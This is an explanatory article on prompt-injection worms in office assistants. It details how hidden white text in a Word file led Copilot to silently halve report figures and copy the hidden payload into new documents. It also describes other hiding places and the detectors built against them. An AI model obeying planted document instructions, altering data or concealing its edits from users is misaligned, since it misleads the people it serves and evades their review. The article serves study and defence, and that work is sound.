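# Self-propagating prompt-injection worms in office document assistants

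## How can text in a document act as an instruction to an AI assistant?

A self-propagating prompt-injection worm is text that gets AI assistants to copy it from one document into the next. The data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated one in Microsoft Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). Hidden instructions in a Word file made Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, change the figures in a report it was drafting and copy the instructions into that report. When someone later used the report as material for another document, the instructions could have the same effect there, even without the original file.

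Copilot in Word is a document assistant, an AI model inside office software that drafts, edits or summarises files at a user's request. The model is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Microsoft's Copilot uses several, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Copilot is now common in offices, with more than 30 million paid seats by Microsoft's count, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. The attack works through the assistant's normal handling of a request.

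### The path of one request

Måløy gives the example of an employee who has to write a financial report. The employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site and planted instructions in the file. The employee then asks Copilot to draft the report with the analysis as a source. Roughly this happens next:

1. The employee types the request and names the source. In Word a user can type a slash and then the name of a file, email or meeting, as Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains.
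2. The software collects the source files and extracts their text. A source file here means any document the assistant reads as material for the task, whether the user attached it or the software found it. Copilot can find material without being pointed to it: Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats and meetings among its sources. The feature that searches them, Work IQ, is on by default for people with the add-on licence.
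3. The software joins everything into one text and sends it to the model. This text is the context. It contains the model's standing instructions, the employee's request and the contents of the source files. The standing instructions come from the vendor, and the user never sees them, as Connell, in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, points out.
4. The model writes a response to the context as a whole. In Word the response can include editing commands as well as prose. An older account, Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, describes how the software adds a set of permitted Office commands to the context for this purpose.
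5. The software checks the response and puts it into the document. Microsoft lists filters for harmful content at this stage, along with security, compliance and privacy checks.

The attacker's words enter at step 2 as part of the market analysis, and after step 3 they are in the same text as the employee's request. The model then has to infer from wording and context which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only information to use, even though a sentence the attacker addressed to the assistant may appear among sentences about market share. According to Måløy, Copilot may then treat the planted instructions as part of the user's request.

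Access rights do not prevent this. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user may already open, which is a sensible protection against leaks between colleagues. But the employee is allowed to open the market analysis, so Copilot can read it too, and the rule does not restrict what the text can do once it is in the context.

Step 5 matters as much as step 2, because it is where the attacker's text can get back into a document. The software saves whatever the model writes into the report, including any copy of the attacker's instructions. The "Edit with Copilot" feature writes only into the document the user has open and cannot create new files, so a planted instruction cannot make it spread copies through a company's folders. When the feature draws on Work IQ in a shared document, it shows the user a preview and waits for confirmation. Elsewhere it changes the document directly,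 and the user can undo the changes. Both arrangements rely on the user noticing that something is wrong.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Security researchers call what happens between steps 3 and 4 prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of, or as well as, those of its user. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), commenting on examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to disregard its directions and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the text might contain trick directions and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 produced the taunt again.

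Willison worried about how developers were building products on GPT-3. They attached whatever text a user supplied to a fixed instruction and sent the combined string to the model. Programmers had made a similar mistake with databases. If a website pastes a visitor's username into a database command, a visitor can enter a "username" that contains another command, and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database treats the username only as data.

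Willison wanted language models to have separate slots for instructions and data, but he didn't know whether anyone could build this. One OpenAI model already took an instruction and an input in separate fields, but injections in the input field still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his post saying that this kind of separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

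These first cases were all direct prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the model directly. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got the bot to recite its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The attacks embarrassed the startup but did not endanger the people typing them. If direct injection were the only kind, an office worker using Copilot on a quarterly report would have little to worry about, since people have little reason to attack their own reports.

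In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA, and Måløy also uses that abbreviation. The attacker does not tamper with the victim's software, and the victim only asks for help with a document.

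Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a part of the page's code that the browser does not display. In one test, the instructions told the chatbot to get the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but didn't say how. The chatbot began with small talk about the user's plans for the next day. When it emerged that the user was a journalist, the chatbot asked whether they wrote under a pen name.

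The researchers also made an observation more relevant to office files. In early 2023, Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed certain well-known attack prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when the text came from a web page, because the filter checked only what the user typed. Vendors have since taken such indirect attacks seriously, and Microsoft now lists them among the things it tests Copilot for.

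Greshake and colleagues also raised the possibility of worms in their 2023 paper. An email assistant that can both read and send messages has everything a self-copying instruction needs to spread, so they built a mock assistant to test this. The model read a message containing the instructions, looked up the user's contacts, and sent the instructions on to them. The mailbox and address book were simulated with prepared content, so the experiment is evidence that a model would carry out these steps, but much weaker evidence that a real product would have allowed them.

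A second experiment in the paper is closer to what later happened in Word, although the attack didn't spread. The assistant had a long-term memory, and the planted instructions got it to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation back from memory, when the instructions took effect again. Måløy's attack is similar, but with a folder of reports used by several colleagues in place of the memory.

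The idea of a self-copying prompt was already three years old in 2026. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes the Word worm as the first hidden-text attack Willison had seen that deliberately copies its own instructions. Måløy makes a narrower and probably safer claim, that it is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents during normal work in a mainstream commercial office suite.

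### How far the word "worm" fits

The payload is the attacker's instructions. In the Word case it has two parts: instructions to do the harm (changing the figures) and instructions to copy the payload. A carrier is a document that contains the payload and can trigger it when an assistant reads the document. A hop is one copying of the payload from a carrier into another document. In Måløy's example, the first hop is from the market analysis to the employee's financial report. The second happens when a colleague uses that report as a source for another, even if the website is clean again and the market analysis has been deleted by then.

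"Worm" has an older and stricter meaning in computing. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and propagate a complete working version of itself to other machines. The paper was prompted by the Internet worm of 2 November 1988, which got into Unix computers through flaws in two network programs and by guessing passwords, without anyone having to open or click anything. Reynolds defines a virus as code that inserts itself into a host and cannot run until someone runs the host. People confused the two even then, and the press mostly called the 1988 program a virus.

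Later definitions keep the distinction. According to IEEE's *Worm*, a worm needs neither a host file nor a user's action to start spreading. The Word attack needs both, since its payload sits inside a document and does nothing until someone asks an assistant to work with that document. This is much more like a virus, which, according to one definition in NIST's glossary entry *virus*, attaches to programs or files and hides there until activated. The closest older relative is probably the macro virus. A macro is a small program stored in an office document, and macro viruses used the macro language to infect documents and templates, according to a malware guide on the Information Security News mailing list.

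The attack runs no program code, so "virus" is not quite the right word for it. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* notes that it needs no macros or conventional malware. The payload consists of sentences, which the assistant copies while doing a legitimate task. Disabling macros, the standard precaution against the older kind of infected document, therefore does not stop it.

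Greshake and colleagues argue that a model processing untrusted text is analogous to a computer executing untrusted code. The analogy helps explain why a document can be dangerous, but the payload does not run as reliably as code does. A computer carries out the same instruction in the same way every time, whereas Microsoft describes AI services as "fallible and probabilistic". A worm can fail to spread at any hop, because a model that followed the payload once might ignore it the next time, or garble the copy so that the new document is harmless.

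The other half of Reynolds's definition, the complete working copy, justifies the name "worm", because after a successful hop the new document has everything it needs to produce the next one. Here, "worm" means a payload that gets assistants to copy it from document to document. It does not move by itself. As The Next Web points out, each hop needs another drafting or editing step with a document carrying the payload in the assistant's context.

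A document worm spreads only when someone has the assistant draft a new document from an infected one, so it can go no faster than people write. The 1988 Morris worm was slowing down computers across the United States within hours, and administrators had cleared it from most of them two or three days after it appeared. If a finance department drafts each quarterly report from the previous one, a document worm may wait three months to spread again. But it needs no one to do anything that looks risky. Older document viruses often needed somebody to open a file they had good reason to distrust, and office workers have had decades of warnings about that. A document worm spreads when someone reuses a colleague's report, a task the assistant is designed to help with.

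## How can an assistant read text that a person cannot see?

A Word file stores its text separately from its formatting, so a colleague's report can contain instructions that a person reading it normally does not see. Text stored this way is called hidden text.

### What a Word file contains

A .docx file is a compressed folder. Anyone who changes its extension to .zip can open it and find a set of files in XML, a format that labels each piece of content with tags. The main file contains the body of the document, and others contain the comments, the styles, and properties such as the title and author.

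Within the body, Word divides each paragraph into runs. A run is a stretch of characters with the same formatting. It consists of the characters and, where needed, a list of properties such as their colour, their size and whether Word should display them at all. This paragraph has two runs:

```
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">Sales rose by 4% in the second quarter. </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
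    <w:rPr>
      <w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>
      <w:sz w:val="16"/>
    </w:rPr>
    <w:t>The canteen closes at three on Fridays.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The first run has no properties of its own, so it appears in the document's normal style. The second has the colour FFFFFF, which is the code for white, and the size 16. Word counts sizes in half-points, so this is eight-point text. On a white page the reader sees one sentence, followed by what looks like empty space:

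> Sales rose by 4% in the second quarter.

A program that extracts the text collects the characters from each run and drops the properties. The model then receives:

> Sales rose by 4% in the second quarter. The canteen closes at three on Fridays.

The model cannot tell from this that the second sentence was white. Copilot in Word also removes colour and font size before the text reaches the model, according to Måløy, whose worm used white eight-point text (quoted in Topfer, 2026, *Hidden instructions in the document*).

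Developers have reasons to drop the formatting, since the colour of a sentence rarely changes its meaning and the tags take up room in the context. But the tags can also help a model recognise a planted instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 instructions that they had found on real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's code, with its tags and comments.

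Some of that drop is misleading, because the code was often too long for a model's context and a fifth of those runs ended in errors. But when the researchers tried a compact description of the page as a browser displays it, only 3.5% of runs had errors, and the models again followed the instruction 1.1% of the time. So the missing formatting probably explains much of the difference. The rates are a poor guide to how well a careful attack would work, since many of the instructions were crude demands for things like random numbers.

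### Other hiding places, and what Document Inspector finds

Besides using white text, an attacker can apply Word's Hidden font effect, which, like font color, is a property of a run, or put text in parts of the file that never appear on the page.

Office's Document Inspector searches a file for things its author may not want to share and can remove them. In Word it is under File, Info, Check for Issues. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* lists what the tool finds. The table compares that list with what a reader sees and what a model may receive.

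| Hiding place | Reader | Document Inspector | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white page | Does not see it | Misses it, according to Microsoft | Receives it in Copilot for Word |
| Hidden font effect | Sees it only after turning on the display of hidden text | Finds it | Depends on how the software extracts text |
| Comments | Sees them unless the display of comments is off | Finds them | Can receive them in Copilot for Word |
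| Metadata, such as title and author | Has to open the file's properties | Finds it | Depends on what the software extracts |
| Image descriptions | Has to open the image's settings or use a screen reader | Not on Microsoft's list | Depends on what the software extracts |
| Speaker notes in PowerPoint | Sees them when editing, but not in the slide show | Finds the text | Depends on what the software extracts |
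| Invisible Unicode characters | Does not see them | Not on Microsoft's list | Received them in an earlier version of Microsoft 365 Copilot |

The last column is the least certain, because extraction programs differ. In a post on Microsoft's community forum, *Custom sensitive info types, hidden text in Word documents*, a user reported that a Microsoft 365 scanner missed a keyword with the Hidden font effect but found it once it was visible. A single unanswered post is weak evidence, and it concerns a different product from Copilot. But Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, similarly reports that the PDF conversion tool pdftotext ignores text in a layer that the author has switched off, while ChatGPT can read it. An organisation therefore can't check a file with one program and assume that its assistant will receive the same text.

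Microsoft advertises that Copilot in Word can read and reply to comment threads, so the text of comments has to reach the model. Image descriptions are another place for text, meant mainly to tell blind people what a picture shows. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in image descriptions on web pages, in metadata, and in comments in the pages' code.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of characters that mirror the ordinary Latin letters but usually do not appear on screen. Unlike white text, these characters may stay hidden even if a reader changes the colour or pastes the text into a plain-text editor. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*, researchers at the security blog Embrace the Red used them to hide instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot in emails and attachments. Microsoft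 has since fixed the problem.

Document Inspector's most important gap for the Word attack is white text. Microsoft states that the Hidden Text check finds only text with the Hidden font effect and does not detect, for example, white text on a white background. The independent site Office Watch reports that another check, "Invisible Content", also removes text in the same colour as its background, but Microsoft's description of that check mentions only objects formatted as invisible. Microsoft's account is safer to rely on, and a user can test it in a minute by typing a white sentence in a blank document and running Document Inspector.

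Microsoft also says that the tool misses objects covered by other objects. According to Office Watch, it also misses the cropped parts of pictures, which stay in the file after they disappear from the page. These gaps are unsurprising because the tool is meant for authors who want to remove things like old comments before sending a document out, and those authors are not trying to fool it.

A person can check for white text by selecting everything in a copy of the document and setting the font colour to Automatic. Topfer points out that this fails on a dark or shaded background, where Automatic becomes white, and that text with the Hidden font effect needs a separate display setting to make it visible. Pasting only the words into a plain-text editor makes both white and tiny text readable, and shows the person something closer to what the model receives.

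### Hidden instructions in papers and job applications

People were already using these methods before the Word worm. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in their papers for AI models that peer reviewers might use. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. In ten papers, the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

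Eighteen is a lower bound. Lin searched public papers for known phrases, which would miss any author who added the instructions to the version for reviewers and deleted them before publishing. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap would work just as well with an instruction that did not help the author. In Lin's tests, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

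The reported numbers are much larger for job applications. The staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). ManpowerGroup's head of AI, Max Leaming, told The Independent that the share among all the company's résumés was probably a single-digit percentage. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that an analysis by Duke University and its partners found concealed instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés on a hiring platform.

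Much of the gap may come from what each group counted. ManpowerGroup's figure is for hidden text of any kind, and applicants were filling résumés with invisible keywords such as "Microsoft Excel" before chatbots became common. Such keywords are meant to fool a search, but they do not tell a model to do anything. The Duke figure covers only hidden instructions, so it is the better guide to prompt injection. Even at 1%, a recruiter with a few hundred applications should expect several to contain such instructions.

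### Comparing the file with the page

Checking for each hiding method separately means that a new method can always get through. A more general test compares the text that a program extracts from a file with the text that someone could see on the page. Murray built a tool called PhantomLint to do this for PDFs and web pages:

1. The tool extracts the text and looks for passages that resemble a list of ten typical instructions to an AI model.
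2. For each suspicious passage, it finds the smallest area of the page that the passage occupies and makes an image of that area.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of words back into text.
4. It compares the two versions. If part of the suspicious passage is missing from the OCR text, the tool reports it as hidden.

In the canteen example, OCR would find the sentence about sales and nothing after it. The test works whether the missing sentence was white, tiny, behind a picture, off the edge of the page or in a custom font whose letters are all blank. At first, OCR could read faint off-white letters that a person would miss, so Murray made the tool blur low-contrast areas before running OCR.

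PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's artificial test files and all 113 real documents, mostly résumés and research papers. It also scanned 3,257 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and raised three alarms, all false. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them before the scan, as Lin suspected people would, or the tool may have missed some.

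PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents is good evidence that the comparison recognises hidden text, but those documents were an easy test of step 1. Murray found them by searching Google for well-known attack phrases, and step 1 looks for similar phrases. An attacker who words the instructions differently might get past step 1, and the comparison would then never run. Running OCR on everything would avoid this, but it would take longer and produce more false alarms. The tool already took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

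Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF before the comparison, but the conversion may leave out comments or other material that the assistant can read, and the comparison would then miss it. Ideally, the comparison would use the same extracted text that the assistant sends to the model.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested a different kind of detector, which uses both the words in a PDF and their placement on the page. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and put hidden instructions in a third of them. In the final test, their detector missed 2 of the 973 files with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught about a quarter. It received only the extracted text, which no longer contained evidence that the instructions had been hidden.

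The detector also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. At that rate, an office that checked 1,000 clean files a day would get about 40 false alarms. The same generator produced the training and test files, which makes the task easier than it would be with real documents. The researchers also tested the detector on a method they had kept out of its training, in which the instructions were spelled out as an acrostic. It was slightly worse than random guessing at telling which of two matching files contained the instructions.

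### Harmless hidden text and visible attacks

Any filter that looks for hidden text will find plenty that is unrelated to attacks. Track Changes keeps deleted words in the file, and Broadcom's *Office documents such as Excel, Word or PPT are triggering incidents* warns customers that these can set off a security scanner even when nobody can see them. Smith (2026), in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, mentions other sources of hidden text, including templates, accessibility work, redactions and formatting mistakes. Searchable scans usually have an invisible layer of text over the picture of each page. The comparison with OCR helps here, because the invisible words should match the visible ones.

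Even a hidden instruction to an AI model may have a legitimate purpose. The organisers of ICML 2026 put one in every paper they sent to reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They used it to make any model that read the paper include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by chance. This way, they caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI.

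In tests before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, far above the rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured. Part of the reason may be that adding a phrase to a review fits the user's task, whereas many of the instructions on web pages told the model to abandon its task.

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference also hid prompts in papers in 2026, to catch AI-written peer reviews. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Auer mistakenly blamed the paper's authors and rejected it, then withdrew the accusation after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

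Wording alone is not a reliable sign of an injection either. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for typical attack phrases and got 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections. The benign matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A filter based on such phrases could also flag a company's own security training material.

An attacker can also leave the instructions visible. When the researchers loaded the affected web pages in a browser, they found 2,939 instructions still present in ordinary page elements, 236 of them visible. The number people could read is probably higher, because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. That is a common accessibility standard, and people with good eyesight can often read text that fails it.

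Topfer notes that instructions can look like ordinary prose or sit in a footnote. An attacker could put them in normal black type in an appendix to a sixty-page market analysis. Comparing the extracted text with the page would then find no difference, and the attack's success would depend partly on whether anyone read the appendix. People often ask an assistant to work from a long report because they don't have time to read it themselves.

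## How did the Copilot for Word worm copy itself into new files?

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist with a doctorate in applied machine learning, published the post about the Word worm on his blog, *En Klype Salt* ("a pinch of salt"), on 28 July 2026. It was the third in a series on Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes the earlier findings. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could make it save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Hidden instructions in emails could also make Copilot in Outlook shift the times in a summary of the user's calendar, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or report that the organisation was under cyberattack.

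Those attacks affected the user whose assistant read the page or email. In Word, Copilot's output is a file, and colleagues may give that file to their own assistants.

*Скрытые команды в Word заставляют Copilot распространять ИИ-червя* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Måløy's attack worked in two versions of Copilot in Word. In the older version, which has a magic-pen icon, the user attaches the source files. The newer version, Edit with Copilot, can also search the user's OneDrive (Microsoft's online file storage) and choose files that seem relevant.

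### The two jobs of the payload

Måløy wrote the payload in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data in labelled fields, and set it in small white type. Its two instructions were to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report Copilot was drafting, and to copy the payload into the report and hide it there. According to TechRadar, Måløy presented the copying as source tracking and the hiding as formatting for readability. Copilot carried out both instructions without telling the user.

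The disguise probably helped, because a company might really want its reports to carry a note about their sources, and adding one fits the task of drafting a report. The hidden instructions in the ICML papers, which got models to add particular phrases to peer reviews, may have worked so often for a similar reason. But Copilot also followed an instruction to halve a company's reported revenue, which is a much stranger request.

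Copilot drops the formatting of source files, so the payload must include an instruction to make the copied text white and small. Otherwise, the text would appear in ordinary type in the new report, and anyone who scrolled to the end would see it. Copilot copies this instruction along with the rest of the payload, so it is present when the new report is later used as a source.

The whole payload is already in the model's context, so the attacker only has to get the model to repeat it. This is easier than writing a program that prints its own code without reading it from a file, because such a program has to contain a description of itself.

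### The first hop

Take Måløy's example of the employee with the tampered market analysis, and suppose the company's revenue for the quarter was $48 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The first hop would go like this:

1. The employee asks Copilot to draft the quarterly report, using the company's accounts and the market analysis as sources.
2. Copilot puts the text of both files into the context. The accounts contain the correct revenue, and the market analysis contains the payload.
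3. The model treats the payload as part of the employee's request. It writes that revenue was $24 million and halves the other amounts too.
4. Copilot adds the payload to the end of the report in white eight-point type.
5. The employee looks through the report, sees nothing wrong, saves it and shares it with colleagues.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the company's finances, because an instruction to halve the figures works on any figures. The market analysis might not even mention the company. The attacker also doesn't need access to the employee's Microsoft account. According to iTnews, a single document with hidden instructions is enough to start the chain. Måløy describes the altered numbers as internal, so the attack damages the company's own information as well as whatever the employee took from the attacker's file.

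At step 5, the employee may not notice the error, because halving every amount keeps their ratios the same. If the company had revenue of $48 million and costs of $36 million, its profit was $12 million, a quarter of its revenue. The report would give revenue of $24 million, costs of $18 million and a profit of $6 million, which is still a quarter. The columns would add up, and growth since last year would look right if Copilot had also halved last year's figures. To find the error, the employee would have to compare the report with the accounts or remember that revenue was about $48 million.

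### The second hop

A month later, a colleague has to write a report for the board and uses the quarterly report as a source:

1. The colleague asks Copilot to draft the board report from the quarterly report.
2. Copilot puts the text of the quarterly report into the context, including the white text at the end. The market analysis is not among the sources.
3. The model follows the payload again, halves the figures and adds another hidden copy.
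4. The colleague saves the board report, which can now do the same to a third document.

The market analysis is no longer needed because the model responds to words in its context, wherever they came from. If Copilot copied the payload exactly, the quarterly report supplies the same words the market analysis did. According to *Hidden instructions in the document*, Måløy published a screenshot of a second hop that worked without the original file.

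What the board reads depends on where Copilot gets the revenue figure:

| Document | Source of the revenue figure | Figure in the source | Figure Copilot writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report | Company accounts | $48 million | $24 million |
| Board report, drafted from the quarterly report | Quarterly report | $24 million | $12 million |
| Board report, with the accounts as an extra source | Company accounts | $48 million | $24 million |

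If the colleague relies on the quarterly report alone, the revenue figure is halved again and the board report gives $12 million. Somebody may then notice that the two reports disagree. If the colleague is more careful and also attaches the accounts, and Copilot takes the revenue from there, the board report gives $24 million, as the quarterly report does. Someone who compared the reports would find that they agreed and would probably conclude that the figure was right.

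If each report took its revenue figure from the last one and halved it, the fifth would put a company with $48 million in revenue at $1.5 million, and someone there would surely notice. Halving works well in a demonstration because the effect is easy to see in a screenshot, but it is a poor guide to how long a worm with a less obvious effect could go undetected.

### What has to go right for one hop

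A hop succeeds only if all of the following happen:

1. The carrier enters the context. The user can attach it, or Copilot can find it in a search. In one of Måløy's demonstrations, the user only asked for a quarterly financial report, and Copilot found the infected document in OneDrive.
2. The model obeys. It has to treat the payload as something to act on, although the user never asked for it and the text arrived in a source file.
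3. Copilot copies the payload whole. If the copy lacks the instruction to halve the figures, the new document can still spread the payload but does no harm. If the copy lacks the instruction to copy, the new document can damage the next report, but the chain ends there.
4. The copy stays hidden. The model could read it just as well in black type, but a person who saw a block of strange instructions at the end of a report would probably delete it.
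5. The user keeps the result. If the employee discards the draft, or copies two paragraphs from it into an email and forgets the rest, the payload goes no further.

The worm can copy itself into a new report even if the model ignores the instruction to halve the figures. That report may be harder to catch, because correct figures give nobody a reason to look for hidden text. The next colleague who uses it might then be the first to get wrong numbers.

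A hop depends on five conditions, so it can fail fairly often even when each one is likely to be met. If each had a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, a hop would succeed about 59% of the time, and two hops in a row about 35%. The 90% figure is made up, and the real chances would differ between companies. A careful finance department might reject most altered reports at the last step, while a busy one might keep nearly all of them.

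Opening an infected file does not meet the first condition. Antipov says that opening the document is not enough and that it has to enter Copilot's context during drafting or editing. Smith notes that Måløy's test did not show anything happening when a person received, previewed or opened a file. McCann (2026), in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs*, quotes a summary of the disclosure that says "simply opening or referencing the poisoned document is enough", but the part about opening is wrong, or at least nobody has shown it. Yet McCann advises companies to teach staff the difference between opening a document and asking an assistant to act on it.

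An employee may have spread the infection without ever opening the infected report, if Copilot found the report in a search. Reading the report in Word without involving Copilot is no reason to think that other files are now infected.

### The harm from a changed report

Måløy's worm damages what security specialists call integrity, meaning that information is correct and that nobody has changed it without permission. It does not steal data or lock it up, as attackers do in most news stories about hacked companies. A company still has the right numbers after a theft, but it may base decisions on wrong ones if a worm has altered its reports. For example, a board that believed revenue had halved might cancel a project or cut jobs, even though the accounts still showed the correct figure.

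The harm grows as the document moves, because people trust it more. An employee might hesitate over a market analysis from the internet but trust a quarterly report from a colleague in finance. Antipov points out that such a report looks like any other internal document and inspires more confidence than a file from outside. Being careful with files from strangers would not have helped the person who prepared the board report, because the quarterly report came from a colleague who didn't know anything was wrong with it.

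The error is also hard to find afterwards. Once a user has approved Copilot's edits, Word no longer shows them as separate changes, according to Cyber Security News in *Microsoft Word Copilot Vulnerability Turns Hidden Prompts Into Self‑Propagating AI Worms*. An investigator would see a wrong figure in a trusted employee's report, which looks just like a typing mistake. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) adds that the attack is difficult to trace to its source because legitimate users create the new files that carry the payload.

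Removing the payload does not correct the figures. If the employee deletes the white text from the quarterly report, the report can no longer infect others, but it still gives revenue as $24 million. Smith therefore advises restoring a version known to be good instead of deleting only the suspicious line. This works when Copilot has edited an existing report, but if it drafted the report from scratch, there may be no good version because the figures were wrong in the first draft. Somebody then has to check every number against the accounts, and do the same for each later report that used any of them.

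Måløy showed this with amounts of money, but a model that can halve an amount can presumably also change a date or a name. CyberInsider (2026) recommends verifying important changes in legal documents as well as financial ones. A wrong deadline in a contract would be harder to notice than a wrong revenue figure, because many people in a company know roughly what its revenue is, but hardly anyone remembers the notice period in a supplier's contract.

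### How good the evidence is

Måløy carried out the demonstration alone, but gave Microsoft instructions for reproducing the attack, videos, a description of the test conditions and the exact prompts. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. This confirmation is the best evidence that the attack was real, since Microsoft could run it on its own product and had an interest in finding that it didn't work.

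The confirmation may not cover everything in the published demonstration, though. The manipulation of financial figures first appears in Måløy's timeline on 9 April, as a new task for the payload, which Måløy reported to Microsoft as a separate case. So Microsoft probably confirmed an earlier payload with a different task in March. Microsoft opened the second case the next day and started work on a mitigation. In July it told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", in a statement that TechRadar prints in full. Microsoft is unlikely to have done this for an attack it didn't think was real, but its response is weaker evidence than an explicit confirmation.

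Måløy's post describes the kind of attack but leaves out the payload's wording, because the attack still worked at publication. This was a responsible choice, but it means that outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. They could test a payload of their own, and if it worked, it would be better evidence than an exact repeat because it would show that the attack does not depend on one person's wording. As of 3 August, nobody had independently reproduced the attack, according to *Hidden instructions in the document*. The screenshots are of limited use for checking, since Måløy blurred the payload. One of them, which Smith reproduces, shows the copied instructions selected near the bottom of a report that Copilot had written.

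The many news stories add little because nearly all of them retell Måløy's post, some carelessly. For example, Cyber Security News attributes the discovery to a researcher called "EN Klype Salt", which is the name of the blog.

More seriously, neither Måløy's summary of the attack nor the press coverage gives a success rate or the number of attempts. The attack evidently does not work every time. Måløy writes that Copilot "may" interpret the instructions as part of the user's request, and Antipov reports that the boundary between data and instructions sometimes fails. Screenshots of a successful attack can be equally convincing whether it works nine times in ten or once in fifty. A one-in-fifty success rate might still make a single attack on one company worthwhile, but a worm has to succeed again at every hop, so at that rate it would usually die out after the first document or two.

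The proof of concept also stops at two hops. The second hop mattered more because it showed that a copy made by Copilot works like the original. If the copy is exact, a third hop should not differ much from the second. But small copying errors could add up over a longer chain, and two hops are too few to show whether they do.

In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) mentions that the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch had recently joked about wanting someone to build this kind of worm, to convince sceptics that the security risks of AI are real. Måløy's demonstration is enough to refute sceptics who believed that such a worm could not work in a mainstream office product, since that takes only one counterexample. A security manager can learn much less from it about how likely the company's own reports are to be infected.

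No one had reported an attack of this kind on a real organisation when Smith and *Hidden instructions in the document* discussed the question, within a week of Måløy's post. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring, and criminals, who usually want money, have no obvious way to earn it by halving the figures in a company's quarterly report. But victims can't be expected to recognise an attack. Unlike ransomware, which demands payment, this worm would leave a few wrong numbers, and the company would most likely blame the person who wrote the report.

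## How would such a worm spread through templates, source files and searches?

Måløy demonstrated a single chain, in which one document infected the next. In an office, several people may reuse the same report, or nobody may, so one carrier can produce many others or none. A carrier can enter the assistant's context in three ways: a user attaches it as a source, a user starts a new document from it, or the software finds it in a search.

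| Route | What the user does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Attaches or names the carrier | Måløy demonstrated it |
| Template: an old report | Saves a copy of the carrier and has the assistant update it | Inferred from how Word copies files |
| Template: a formal Word template | Starts a document from a template that contains the payload | Inferred from how Word copies files |
| Search | Asks for a document without naming the carrier | Måløy demonstrated it with OneDrive; other locations are inferred |

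### Attaching a carrier

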